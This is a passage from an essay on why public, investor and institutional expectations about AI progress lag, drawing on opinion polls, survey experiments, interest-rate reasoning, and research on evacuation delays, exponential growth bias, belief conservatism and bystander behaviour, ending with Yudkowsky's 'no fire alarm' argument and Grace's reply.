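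| Who answered | What they forecast | Expected wait from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| US public (AIMS) | Artificial general intelligence, undefined | 2 years |
| US public (AIMS) | Human-level AI, undefined | 5 years |
| US public (AIMS) | Artificial superintelligence, undefined | 5 years |
| Metaculus | "Weak" general AI, with set criteria | about 3 years |
| Metaculus | General AI, with stricter criteria | 9 years |
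| AI researchers | Machines that outperform humans at every task (50% chance) | 24 years |

In 2023, the median American said they expected artificial general intelligence by 2025, more than two decades before researchers expected machines that could outdo people at everything. Taken literally, that answer means the public's expectations did not lag and were, if anything, far too early.

The literal reading is probably wrong, mainly because the survey respondents were forecasting different things. The Sentience Institute deliberately left its terms undefined to find out what the public understood by them. In mid-2023, someone who took "general" to mean that one program could write a poem, answer a medical question and plan a holiday might reasonably have thought that such AI had almost arrived. The researchers, however, were asked when machines would beat humans at every task. Definitions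 also affect practised forecasters' answers. Metaculus users' dates for weak and strict general AI were about six years apart. Another set of criteria led them to expect superintelligence four years before general AI, although most writers regard superintelligence as more advanced.

There is also reason to doubt that people who say "five years" have a date in mind. They may simply mean "fairly soon". The median forecast was five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence, although superintelligence is by definition far more capable. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes another part of the AIMS survey, in which people forecast when AI would become sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences. The median answer was five years in both late 2021 and spring 2023. People who had meant 2026 the first time should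 have answered "about three and a half years" the second time, unless something had made them expect sentient AI later. Their other answers suggest the opposite, since they had become more inclined to see minds in AI.

The wording of a survey's options can shift results by as much as many of the differences that pollsters report. In the same 2023 survey, 71% of respondents supported government regulation to slow AI development, but 37% opposed it when the question asked about opposition instead. These figures add up to 108%, so some people must agree with whichever version they are shown.

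A Swedish survey suggests the opposite. In *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), 28.4% of respondents expected artificial general intelligence ever to arrive, and they typically placed it more than 20 years away, no sooner than the researchers' median of 2047. The Swedes answered two years after the Americans, when AI was much more capable, so progress in AI can't explain why their expectations were later. National differences might, but so might the form of the question. Asking first whether something will happen gives doubters an easy way to say no, while asking only when it will happen pushes them towards a date. Unfamiliar terms confused respondents in Sweden as well. About a third expected AI to lead to uncontrollable superintelligent machines, slightly more than expected general intelligence, even though most definitions of superintelligence presuppose general intelligence.

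When a question names a concrete task, the public instead expects slower progress than experts do. On the LEAP panel, the public's expected date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably was seven years later than the experts', even though that public sample was unusually engaged. Together, these surveys suggest that many people vaguely expect something big soon but expect slow progress on any particular ability. The specific expectations matter more for judging normalcy overhang, because a nurse deciding whether to retrain, for example, needs to know which parts of her work AI will do in 2030, and a prediction of undefined "superintelligence in five years" doesn't tell her that.

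### How worried people are

Polls find widespread worry about AI, however the question is worded. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, polled 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both parties chose "too quickly" (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans).

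In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49% called the pace too fast, 15 points fewer than in the AP-NORC poll three years later. Most of this apparent rise may come from how the surveys treated people who weren't sure. In the AIMS survey, 19% of respondents were uncertain, whereas almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three answers. Among the AIMS respondents who gave a definite answer, 60% said "too fast".

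*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys to see how far wording affects the results. It includes only surveys that recruited people at random, because polls that anyone can sign up for are sometimes badly wrong. The positive share depended heavily on whether people could choose a middle answer. In Pew's survey of June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March, which asked people to choose whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. The negative shares differ by only three points, but the positive share is almost four times as large in the Quinnipiac poll.

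All five surveys had more negative than positive answers, and the balance has become more negative. When Pew first asked in 2021, about two people were mainly concerned for every one who was mainly excited. By 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. Pew described AI slightly differently in 2021, but that is unlikely to account for so large a change. Opinion also shifted markedly in September 2026, so polls taken before and after that month are not quite comparable.

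That may be one reason estimates of the gap between the parties vary so much. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, a difference of 7 points. In the AP-NORC poll three months later, the difference was 22 points. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), also from September, found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Timing and wording both changed, so it is hard to tell how much the gap really grew.

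Many Americans also worry that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 38% were very concerned about this and 35% were somewhat concerned. Roser takes this to mean that 73% believe there is such a risk. That is probably true if even a small chance counts as a risk, but someone who is somewhat concerned could think the chance is one in two or one in ten thousand. Because the answers don't include a probability or a date, we can't compare them with expert forecasts or tell from them what the respondents ought to do.

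Still, someone who thinks AI is developing too fast must at least think it is developing, so these polls are evidence against one simple account of normalcy overhang, in which most people haven't noticed anything unusual happening. If the public's overhang is large, it must come more from vague expectations and unchanged plans than from a lack of concern.

### Whether beliefs change plans

In the 2024 survey in the United States, Germany and Italy, Battiston and colleagues asked respondents whether they would be willing to sign one of three petitions about automation and AI: one in favour of the technology, one against it, and one balanced between the two. Almost 43% said yes. At the end of the survey, respondents could follow a link to Change.org and sign. About 3% of the sample did, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they were willing.

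Part of this gap comes from the survey itself. Saying yes is easy and pleases the interviewer, while signing means opening another website and leaving a name in public. A single signature also makes almost no difference to policy, so someone deeply worried about AI could reasonably not bother. Still, 3% is not negligible, since the researchers calculate that the same rate across the whole population would produce 6.8 million signatures in the United States alone.

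As part of an experiment in the survey, most respondents read an invented political speech about AI before answering the questions about policy. A pessimistic speech, which warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. A balanced speech raised it by 4 points. But the balanced speech also made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition, as did an optimistic one. Perhaps hearing both sides convinced them that the problem was real but left them unsure which petition was right.

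Menon and Zhang tested whether people's views change when they are told that advanced AI will arrive sooner. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. One group read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. The control group read no timeline. All participants then estimated when their own job and other people's jobs would be automated, rated their confidence and their worry about losing work, and gave their views on policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

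People told to expect mass automation in two years did not respond very differently from people told to expect it in 36 years, as would be expected if people planned around forecasts. *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Menon and Zhang, 2025) reports that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for a basic income, retraining or limits on automation. When the researchers combined the groups, reading any of the three texts raised concern about technological unemployment but had no effect on policy preferences. *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an article from Menon's university, UC Merced, reports that the increase in worry was modest and that views about when job losses would happen barely moved. Only the text with the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss on its own.

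The experiment could have missed small effects. With about 610 people in each group, the difference between two groups on a yes-or-no question has a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points, so an effect of 3 or 4 points would usually go undetected. The speeches in the three-country survey had effects of about that size, which the researchers could detect only because their sample was nearly five times as large. But even a 4-point change would be tiny given how far apart two years and 36 years are.

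Menon and Zhang describe beliefs about automation as stubborn. Respondents may also have doubted the forecast. A paragraph from an unfamiliar source is weak evidence, and a claim that AI would replace nurses and teachers within two years deserved doubt. The 2060 text had the strongest effect, and the UC Merced article suggests it may have been the most credible. People who ignored the 2026 text were right, because AI has had no large effect on employment so far. A different forecast date also gives people little reason to change their policy views if they already support retraining, and no reason if they oppose a basic income on principle.

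The experiment is also nearly three years old. When Menon and Zhang ran it, few people had used AI for anything longer than a conversation, and the respondents read about future systems instead of watching one work. Watching AI work may change people's views more than reading about it. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues in which workers watched videos of language models performing the most common task in their own occupation. The videos changed support for taxes on automation and for AI regulation, though not for ordinary redistribution. If that holds more widely, people revise their views when they see AI do their own work, which for many will be long after benchmarks show that it can.

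Voting is another way to act on a belief, but Americans who worry about AI have no obvious party to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. A voter who shares those aims but sees no difference between the candidates on AI will sensibly vote on something else, which looks like action lag in the election figures. Anthis and colleagues make a related point about recycling, which few people took up voluntarily even where many would vote to make it compulsory, since some changes make sense only if everybody makes them together.

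### What interest rates imply about investors' beliefs

Financial markets offer a different kind of test, because investors lose money if they act on the wrong beliefs. The efficient-market hypothesis (EMH) holds that prices already reflect what investors know. In January 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* that anyone who expected transformative AI soon should want to save less and borrow more, whether they expected it to go well or badly. People who think AI is about to make everyone rich have little reason to save, because a dollar will be worth less to them later than it is today, and people who think AI is about to kill everyone don't expect to live to spend their savings. Either belief would lead lenders to demand a higher return, which would raise real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation).

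Economists summarise the argument in a version of the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *θg* + *δ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how much people prefer having things sooner, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, *θ* is how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer, and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction. Suppose *ρ* is 1% and *θ* is 1. With expected growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If people were certain that growth was about to jump to 30%, the rate would be 31%. If they expected 2% growth but a 5% chance of extinction each year, it would be 8%.

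Rates have been far below such levels. The real yield on ten-year US government bonds, measured from inflation-linked bonds, was about −1% for much of 2021 and around 1.5% when the three economists published their argument. From then until the end of 2025 it mostly stayed between 1% and 2.5%. Nearly all of the rise came in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, when central banks were raising rates to fight inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors as a whole did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within about thirty years.

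The conclusion is best supported as a claim about confident expectations. Few investors are certain about AI, and a moderate probability affects rates much less than the examples above suggest. Suppose an investor assigns probability *p* to human extinction before a bond matures in *N* years. The repayment is then worth nothing with probability *p*, so the bond's price should fall by that fraction and its yearly yield should rise by −ln(1 − *p*)/*N*. The prospect of an economic boom has a similar but somewhat smaller effect, because repayment during a boom would still be worth something to the investor, though less than usual.

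| Chance of extinction before the bond matures | Rise in 10-year yield | Rise in 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

Ten-year yields of around 2% are hard to reconcile with investors thinking that transformation within the decade is as likely as not. But they are consistent with investors putting the chance at 5% or even 10%, because ordinary causes quite often move yields by a percentage point. Large government deficits push rates up, and so does heavy borrowing to build data centres, even if the lenders expect nothing more than a profitable industry. Strong demand for safe assets pushes rates down, and AI could do the same if workers who fear for their jobs save more.

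Rates can also stay low when some investors have good reason to expect them to soar. These investors could bet against long-term bonds, but the bet would lose money every month until enough others agreed, and fund managers rarely have clients patient enough for that. A bet on extinction can benefit investors only by letting them borrow and spend beforehand. The formula also assumes that bondholders would be the ones to get richer. If the gains went mostly to the owners of a few AI companies, many savers would have no reason to expect a future dollar to matter less to them.

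Investors have noticed AI. Golden reports that Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November 2026 was the most valuable in history. This is compatible with moderate interest rates, because a company can become enormously profitable by taking business from others while the economy as a whole grows at its usual pace. Someone who bought both Anthropic's shares and a thirty-year government bond that week would have been consistent if they expected AI to be the most successful industry of their lifetime in an otherwise familiar world, but the bond would have been a poor investment if they expected what many of Anthropic's own staff expect.

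## Why individuals adjust their expectations slowly

Most research on why people are slow to change their expectations concerns subjects other than AI, such as evacuations, epidemics and the weather. It suggests that expectations about AI may lag because people misread the evidence, see too little of it, or have good reasons to ignore it.

### Treating danger as normal

People who hear a strange noise usually assume the most familiar explanation and carry on. This habit saves time because most strange noises are harmless, but in a disaster it becomes normalcy bias. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center in New York, firefighters found people still at their desks six hours after the first evacuation order.

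*The World Trade Center evacuation study* (Gershon, Magda and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 1,444 people who escaped from the two towers on 11 September 2001. On average, people set off six minutes after the first plane struck, and about five of those minutes passed before they decided to leave. The slowest took 44 minutes to set off. Once they had decided, 74% did something else first, such as gathering belongings (40%), looking for friends or colleagues (33%) or making a phone call (18%). Most of the delay, though, came before the decision and was therefore closer to expectation lag than to action lag.

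Only 49% of respondents thought at first that the situation was serious and that they would have to leave immediately. The odds of starting to leave quickly were nearly four times as high for them as for the others. But respondents were answering from memory, so those who left quickly may have recalled more alarm than they felt.

NIST, the US government institute that investigated the disaster, interviewed a random sample of 803 survivors by telephone. In the north tower, the median delay before leaving was 3 minutes on most floors and 5 minutes on the floors just below the impact, where the signs of danger were clearest. Looking for more information first was one of the best predictors of delay. People who saw stronger signs of danger apparently had more reason to leave, but also more to find out about.

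Some of the delay came from trusting an official source that turned out to be wrong, rather than from bias. The second plane hit the south tower 16 minutes after the first hit the north tower. Shortly before the second plane hit, an announcement told people in the south tower to return to their offices. Gershon and colleagues found that people who heard an announcement tended to start evacuating later. NIST estimated that about a quarter of the people above the 78th floor of the south tower had not got below the impact zone when the plane hit. Few of them survived to be surveyed, so the average delays leave out many of the people for whom delay mattered most.

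Clearer information can reduce the time people spend seeking confirmation. *Evacuation behaviors and emergency communications* reports that in an unannounced drill at an underground station, evacuation took up to 9 minutes when people heard only an alarm, and 1 to 7 minutes when they also got spoken messages, directions from staff or information on screens.

The habit of seeking confirmation describes the public's response to AI better than normalcy bias in the strict sense, which is a poor fit because most Americans say AI is developing too quickly. A person who reads that AI has proved a famous conjecture may ask a friend who works in technology and wait to hear what others think. Checking is also more reasonable for her than for someone deciding whether to evacuate an office, because leaving a career can set her back years, while an evacuation takes an hour or so.

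Alarm can also fade. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* describes interviews with World Trade Center evacuees, some of whom felt at risk immediately but safer later, when the signs of danger reaching them were weaker. Someone alarmed by one AI model could likewise relax during a few quiet months, even if progress continues at the same pace.

### Adding instead of multiplying

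Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly exponential growth compounds, affects even people who follow measurements of AI progress. Suppose AI could complete only one-hour tasks four months ago and can complete two-hour tasks today. Someone who expects the same gain every four months will predict three-hour tasks four months from now and five-hour tasks in a year. If ability is in fact doubling every four months, AI will be completing four-hour tasks in four months and 16-hour tasks in a year.

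| Length of task AI can complete (hours) | Today | In 4 months | In 8 months | In 1 year | In 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an hour every four months | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Doubling every four months | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 128 |

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue exponential series by intuition. Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* summarises the result with a formula. When a quantity grows by a factor of *e*^*b* each year, people extend it as if the factor were *αe*^(*βb*). For most people, *β* was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph, while *α* varied from person to person.

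If an index rises from 3 in 1971 to 7, 20, 55 and then 148 in 1975, it is growing about 2.7-fold a year (*b* = 1) and should reach 22,026 in 1980. A person with *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2 assumes it will grow only 1.22-fold a year and predicts about 400, which is too low by a factor of 55. If shown the data on a graph, the same person would predict about 180.

Seeing more data points doesn't help people extrapolate exponential growth, as Wagenaar and Timmers found in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978). But when Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 students series that shrank exponentially instead of growing, underestimation fell considerably and about a quarter of the students answered correctly. People might therefore follow AI progress more easily as a falling cost per task than as a rising time horizon.

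*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) calls the 1975 study seriously flawed, so its exact figures deserve little weight, but other research supports the general finding. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020, when known US cases of Covid-19 were doubling about every three days.

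In the first experiment, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth over the period by 46%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. In the second, participants who first read a three-sentence reminder that cases kept doubling made guesses closer to the true curve and supported social distancing more than those who didn't read it.

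The third experiment is the most informative about the cause. All participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days ahead. One group answered directly. The other worked towards the answer in five three-day steps, and its final estimates were 2.7 times as high. This group also gave more support to distancing and a lockdown. Both groups had the same facts from the same source, so distrust can't explain the difference. The effects on support were less certain than those on estimates (*p* = 0.019 in the second experiment and 0.024 in the third). *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* reports a similar result from Germany, where teaching people about exponential growth reduced the bias and increased their consent to restrictions.

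The bias probably matters most for officials, journalists and investors who have seen a chart of AI progress and try to extend it, since people who have never seen one have nothing to extrapolate. Expertise may not protect them, because the error persists even among people with an advanced education in mathematics, according to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*. A forecast below the trend is not always a mistake, however, since exponential growth eventually ends and a forecaster may have a reason to expect a limit soon.

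### Changing one's mind too little

Even people who notice the evidence may give it too little weight. From the 1960s, the American psychologist Ward Edwards and others compared people's changes of mind with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism* (Corner, Harris and Hahn, 2010) describes the usual experiment. One bag holds 60% red chips and 40% blue, and another holds the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws chips from it, and the participant judges which bag it is.

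Before any draw, the odds that the bag is mostly red are 1 to 1. A red chip is 1.5 times as likely to come from a mostly red bag as from the other (0.6/0.4), so each red chip multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each blue chip divides them by 1.5. If the experimenter draws six red chips and two blue, the blue chips cancel two of the red ones, leaving odds of 1.5^4, or about 5 to 1, which is an 84% probability that the bag is mostly red.

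Participants usually adjusted their answers in the right direction but not far enough. Edwards estimated in *Conservatism in human information processing* that it took two to five observations to change people's opinions as much as one should have. If it took two, the four extra red chips would have the effect of two, and the participant would answer 69%. If it took five, they would have the effect of four-fifths of a chip, and the answer would be 58%.

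Edwards thought the main cause was that people understood individual observations but combined them badly. Someone could make the same mistake with AI by accepting that it can write software, solve famous mathematical problems and carry out research tasks, but treating each as a special case and never asking what they imply together.

Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that people revised their beliefs less than Bayes' theorem prescribes, and that the gap grew when each observation was more informative. If that holds outside the laboratory, the public should underreact most to the strongest evidence, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Participants also learned more when their answers affected their pay, so part of the error may come from lack of effort. The experiments in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic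 reasoning* found that many individuals updated too little, but that people varied widely.

AI achievements often share a cause, unlike draws of coloured chips from a bag, which are independent. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems at once, one advance in its models could have produced them all, so a reader who counted them as ten separate pieces of evidence would have adjusted their expectations too far. Treating the ten as two or three would look like conservatism in Edwards's sense, but it might be correct. The bags also have known proportions, while nobody knows exactly how much more likely a given AI result is if, say, most office work will be automated by 2035 than if it won't be.

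### A moving standard of normal

People can come to see repeated change as normal. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured how soon people stop remarking on unusual weather, using 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They compared the number of tweets about the weather in each county each week with local temperatures since the 1980s.

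People at first tweeted more about the weather when it was unusually cold in a cold season, but they no longer did so once the unusual cold had recurred for more than five years in a row. The extra tweets about unusual heat faded even sooner, although the estimates for heat were less precise. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced between two and eight years earlier. They had not become more comfortable in extreme temperatures, though. Even after years of exposure, their tweets on other subjects still became more negative in such temperatures.

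Moore and colleagues then applied this moving baseline to projections of severe warming. Although temperatures rose a great deal over the century, 26% of years were cooler than people would have expected.

People who regard today's AI models as normal have an up-to-date view of what the models can do, but they may forget how recently the models couldn't do it, and so lose a reason to expect next year's models to be very different. This shifting baseline can hide AI progress only if people get used to new abilities within months, much faster than they get used to changes in the weather. Even at a seven-month doubling time, METR's time horizon grows nearly 11-fold in two years, so anyone comparing today's AI with the AI of two years ago should still find the progress astonishing.

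AI researchers have long complained of a related habit, the "AI effect", in which people stop calling a task "AI" once a machine can do it. Chess was a standard test of machine intelligence until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, when many people dismissed the win as mere calculation. This was partly fair, because Deep Blue could do little except play chess. The habit becomes an error when people decide that each task AI masters required little intelligence, and never raise their opinion of AI.

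How change is presented also affects whether people notice it. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, ran experiments with 799 people. According to the team's own account, *Informing the Boiling Frog*, some participants saw a graph of a fictional town's winter temperatures, and others saw a record of whether its lake had frozen each year. The underlying trends were equally strong. Participants who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change on the town 0.4 standard deviations higher, which means the average rating in that group was higher than about two-thirds of the ratings in the other. In a follow-up with 398 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to perceive a sudden shift in the gradual trend, and agreed more on when it had happened.

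A time horizon is like the temperature graph, and a famous problem that is either solved or unsolved is like the lake. News of a proof may therefore change more minds than a chart, while giving the false impression that AI improved overnight. However, *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* found that record heat made people more likely to think the year's daytime heat had been unusually bad, but had no clear effect on their belief in climate change. Likewise, news of a proof might persuade people that AI is good at mathematics without changing their expectations about their own jobs.

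### Judging AI by the wrong version

People can reason well about AI and still have outdated expectations because of what they have seen of it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* contrasts a typical manager, who uses AI to search the web and improve emails, with an Anthropic employee, who watches new models improve all day. AI companies work with models weeks before the public can use them, and have early training results for later models months ahead.

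Old impressions can also last. TechRadar's *I tried to tell you about living in AI Time* (2026) discusses an essay by Matt Shumer, head of the AI company OthersideAI. Shumer argues that many people gave up on AI after it made mistakes a couple of years ago and don't know how much it has improved. He also warns against judging the technology by free versions of chatbots, which he says don't represent the best available.

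These gaps differ greatly in size. Suppose time horizons double every four months. A company that tests a model two months before release sees a horizon only 1.4 times as long as the one its customers see. If a free chatbot performs like the best paid one of six months earlier, its users see a horizon 2.8 times too short. Someone who last tried AI two years ago imagines a horizon 64 times too short. For most people, then, secrecy inside the companies probably matters less than having outdated experience with AI or none at all.

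Newer AI models won't change everyone's impression, because many of the largest gains have been in programming and mathematics. A manager whose chatbot already wrote good emails last year will notice little improvement this year, and she may be right that AI has barely changed her work. But she would be wrong to assume that it has changed programmers' work as little, or that it will remain unable to do her more complicated tasks.

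Unlike the psychological biases, exposure to AI can explain why AI company staff expect more from AI than other workers do, and why videos of AI at work changed some workers' views on policy. But these staff differ from the public in other ways, including an enthusiasm for AI that may have led them to the job. Access alone also isn't enough, as Clark found after his paternity leave.

### Good reasons to ignore a forecast

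Shumer may be right, but he sells AI products, so readers who know that have reason to be wary. Corner and colleagues argue that similar wariness could explain much of the conservatism in the experiments with bags of chips. Experimenters often chose the chips by touch while claiming to draw at random. A participant who suspected this should have changed her mind less than Bayes' theorem requires for random draws.

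Suppose the participant thinks that the experimenter shows the true colour of each chip 80% of the time and the opposite colour otherwise. Her chance of seeing red is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% if the bag is 60% red, and 44% if it is 60% blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds that the bag is mostly red by 1.27 instead of 1.5. After six red chips and two blue, she should be 72% confident that the bag is mostly red, not 84%. An experimenter who assumes that everyone trusts him would think her reasoning was biased.

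Many people hear AI companies' warnings in this way. As Axios points out, a company that warns of catastrophe while spending heavily to speed up development may seem hypocritical or appear to be marketing itself. Repeating the warning adds little, because people doubt the company itself. A warning from someone who has resigned over the issue deserves more weight, as does a result that outsiders have checked. Outsiders have checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so distrust of Anthropic is not a good reason to doubt it.

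Past false alarms also give people reason to doubt new warnings. Among the World Trade Center evacuees, 26% had heard false fire alarms at least once a month, which adds up to more than 70 over six years, their average time working there. Someone who had heard that many could reasonably put the chance that the next alarm was real at around 1 in 70. People who follow AI have also heard premature forecasts, including some that predicted very fast progress by mid-2025.

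A precaution against an unlikely danger is still worth taking if the probability of the danger, multiplied by the loss the precaution would prevent, is greater than what you give up by taking it. At a 1-in-70 chance of danger, walking downstairs is sensible because it takes half an hour and could save a life. Only 5% of the evacuees said they had been reluctant to leave because they might waste time on a false alarm. But giving up a good job on a 1-in-70 chance that AI will soon replace it would usually be foolish.

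Some people, such as a retired person whose plans don't depend on AI, have no useful precaution to take. Economists call it "rational inattention" when people ignore information that isn't worth the effort to follow. This inattention should end when a decision approaches. A nurse, for example, can reasonably ignore AI for most of the year, but should look into it properly before she pays for a new qualification.

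### How to tell bias from reasonable doubt

Bias and reasonable doubt can produce the same survey answers, and Menon and Zhang's experiment could not separate the two. Experiments that change one thing at a time would provide better evidence.

Researchers could attribute the same forecast to an AI company, a university and a known critic of AI. If people doubt forecasters' motives, they should respond most to the critic and least to the company. If they respond equally little to all three, conservatism is the more likely explanation. The test should also include reassuring forecasts, because a careful sceptic would discount an AI company's promise that jobs are safe, whereas someone with a bias towards normality would accept it readily.

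The step-by-step method of Lammers and colleagues would work for AI with few changes. Everyone would learn the current time horizon and its doubling time, and one group would work out each doubling before forecasting the time horizon two years ahead. Distrust or an expected slowdown should affect both groups alike, so if that group's forecasts were much higher, at least part of the usual underestimate would be due to exponential growth bias.

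Researchers could test the effect of exposure by having a random half of a group use the best model available to paying users on tasks from their own work for several weeks, then comparing the two halves' forecasts. Paying people for accurate answers would help identify inattention, since those who hadn't bothered to think should improve when money depends on it.

How people behave before large decisions may be the most useful evidence. Testing a current model on the work a degree leads to takes an afternoon, which is very little time to spend before committing to four years of fees. Even a student who distrusts every forecast about AI has good reason to do it. If most applicants don't, and can't give a reason, their choice would not be explained by doubt about the forecasters or by a lack of power over events.

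## Why groups wait for a shared signal and then move together

People judge danger partly by watching one another, so a group can stay calm even when most of its members are uneasy. *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968) describes a psychology experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while white smoke entered the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors told to ignore it.

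The psychologists also tested eight groups of three ordinary participants. If each person had been as likely to report the smoke as someone alone, someone would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). But nobody reported it in five of the eight groups, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough.

Most of those who stayed decided the smoke was harmless. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a gas to make them answer truthfully. This looks like pluralistic ignorance, in which each person hides their unease, sees the others looking calm and concludes that there is nothing to worry about. Some may also have stayed because they would have been embarrassed to run from steam.

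Anonymous polls can help separate these two causes in the case of AI. People reassured by others' calm would tell a pollster they saw little danger, whereas people afraid of looking foolish would admit their worry to a pollster but keep quiet in company. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 US adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and SmarterArticles reports that 53% answered "somewhat" or "very" likely. False reassurance therefore can't explain most of the public's quietness about AI at the time. Embarrassment might explain it, but so might having nothing useful to do about the danger.

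### The fire alarm argument

*There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with the smoke-filled room experiment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has long warned about AI, wrote it in response to people who wanted to postpone work on AI safety until AGI was closer. He argued that they were waiting for a signal that would make it socially safe to act, and that AI progress would never provide one, so they would wait too long.

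Yudkowsky observes that people leave readily when a fire alarm sounds but hesitate when they see smoke coming from under a door, even though the smoke is stronger evidence of fire. He could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. He infers that people hesitate at smoke because they fear looking foolish, not because they doubt the danger. An alarm removes that fear by creating common knowledge, since everyone has heard it and knows that everyone else has too.

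Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, disputes this account in *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021). She points out that people often ignore real fire alarms or wait for somebody to tell them what to do. Those who leave may do so because the noise is unbearable or someone in authority insists. She suspects alarms save lives mostly by waking people up or warning those who can't see the smoke.

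Grace also doubts that the fear of seeming frightened is special. She would find wearing a cape in public, or leaving a room because banknotes were falling outside the window, about as hard as showing fear. Any unusual act attracts attention and can look like an attempt to lead the group. Embarrassment also can't easily explain why, in another of Latané and Darley's experiments, people responded more slowly to an emergency when they knew that others were aware of it, even though the others couldn't see how they responded.

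Yudkowsky next argues that every sign of approaching AGI will be open to dispute. AI will tend to master first the impressive tasks whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so a sceptic can always reply that the task turned out to be easy. Experts can't settle the dispute, because they judge how far away AGI is by how hard their own work feels with current tools. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one.

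Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One predicted that AI would not reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test the ability to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was 50% or 60%. Within a few months researchers raised it to about 70%, which made the prediction look less safe, though it had not yet failed.

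AI progress since 2025 supports this part of the argument. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives a hypothetical example of an alarm in which an AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and there is wide agreement that general human-level reasoning will soon follow. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, but there was no such agreement, and few people changed their plans. Even after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, people could still disagree about how close AGI was, because AI models still did worse on tasks whose answers a computer can't check.

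Grace answers that people can make alarms. A fire alarm works partly because somebody decided long before the fire what everyone should do when it sounded, when caution did not look like panic. She also expected a change in the social situation to work better as an alarm than a technical result. She thought an announcement by the physicist Stephen Hawking that AI was a problem would be more like a fire alarm than AI's victory at the board game Go, because someone else would have taken responsibility for judging the danger. A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms* replied that the rarity of natural alarms is bad news, because creating common knowledge takes resources and won't happen unless somebody provides them.

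Finally, Yudkowsky claims that without an alarm people will keep putting off action. When his research institute was short of money, he noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" often had the same plan a year later. He expected governments to behave similarly, because an institution that has ignored strong evidence is unlikely to respond well to slightly stronger evidence.

He proposes a way to check your reasons for waiting. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years, and this seems too uncertain to act on. Now imagine that everyone else gives the same estimate and agrees on what to do about it. If acting feels much easier, your hesitation was about other people's opinions, since the uncertainty about AGI hasn't changed.

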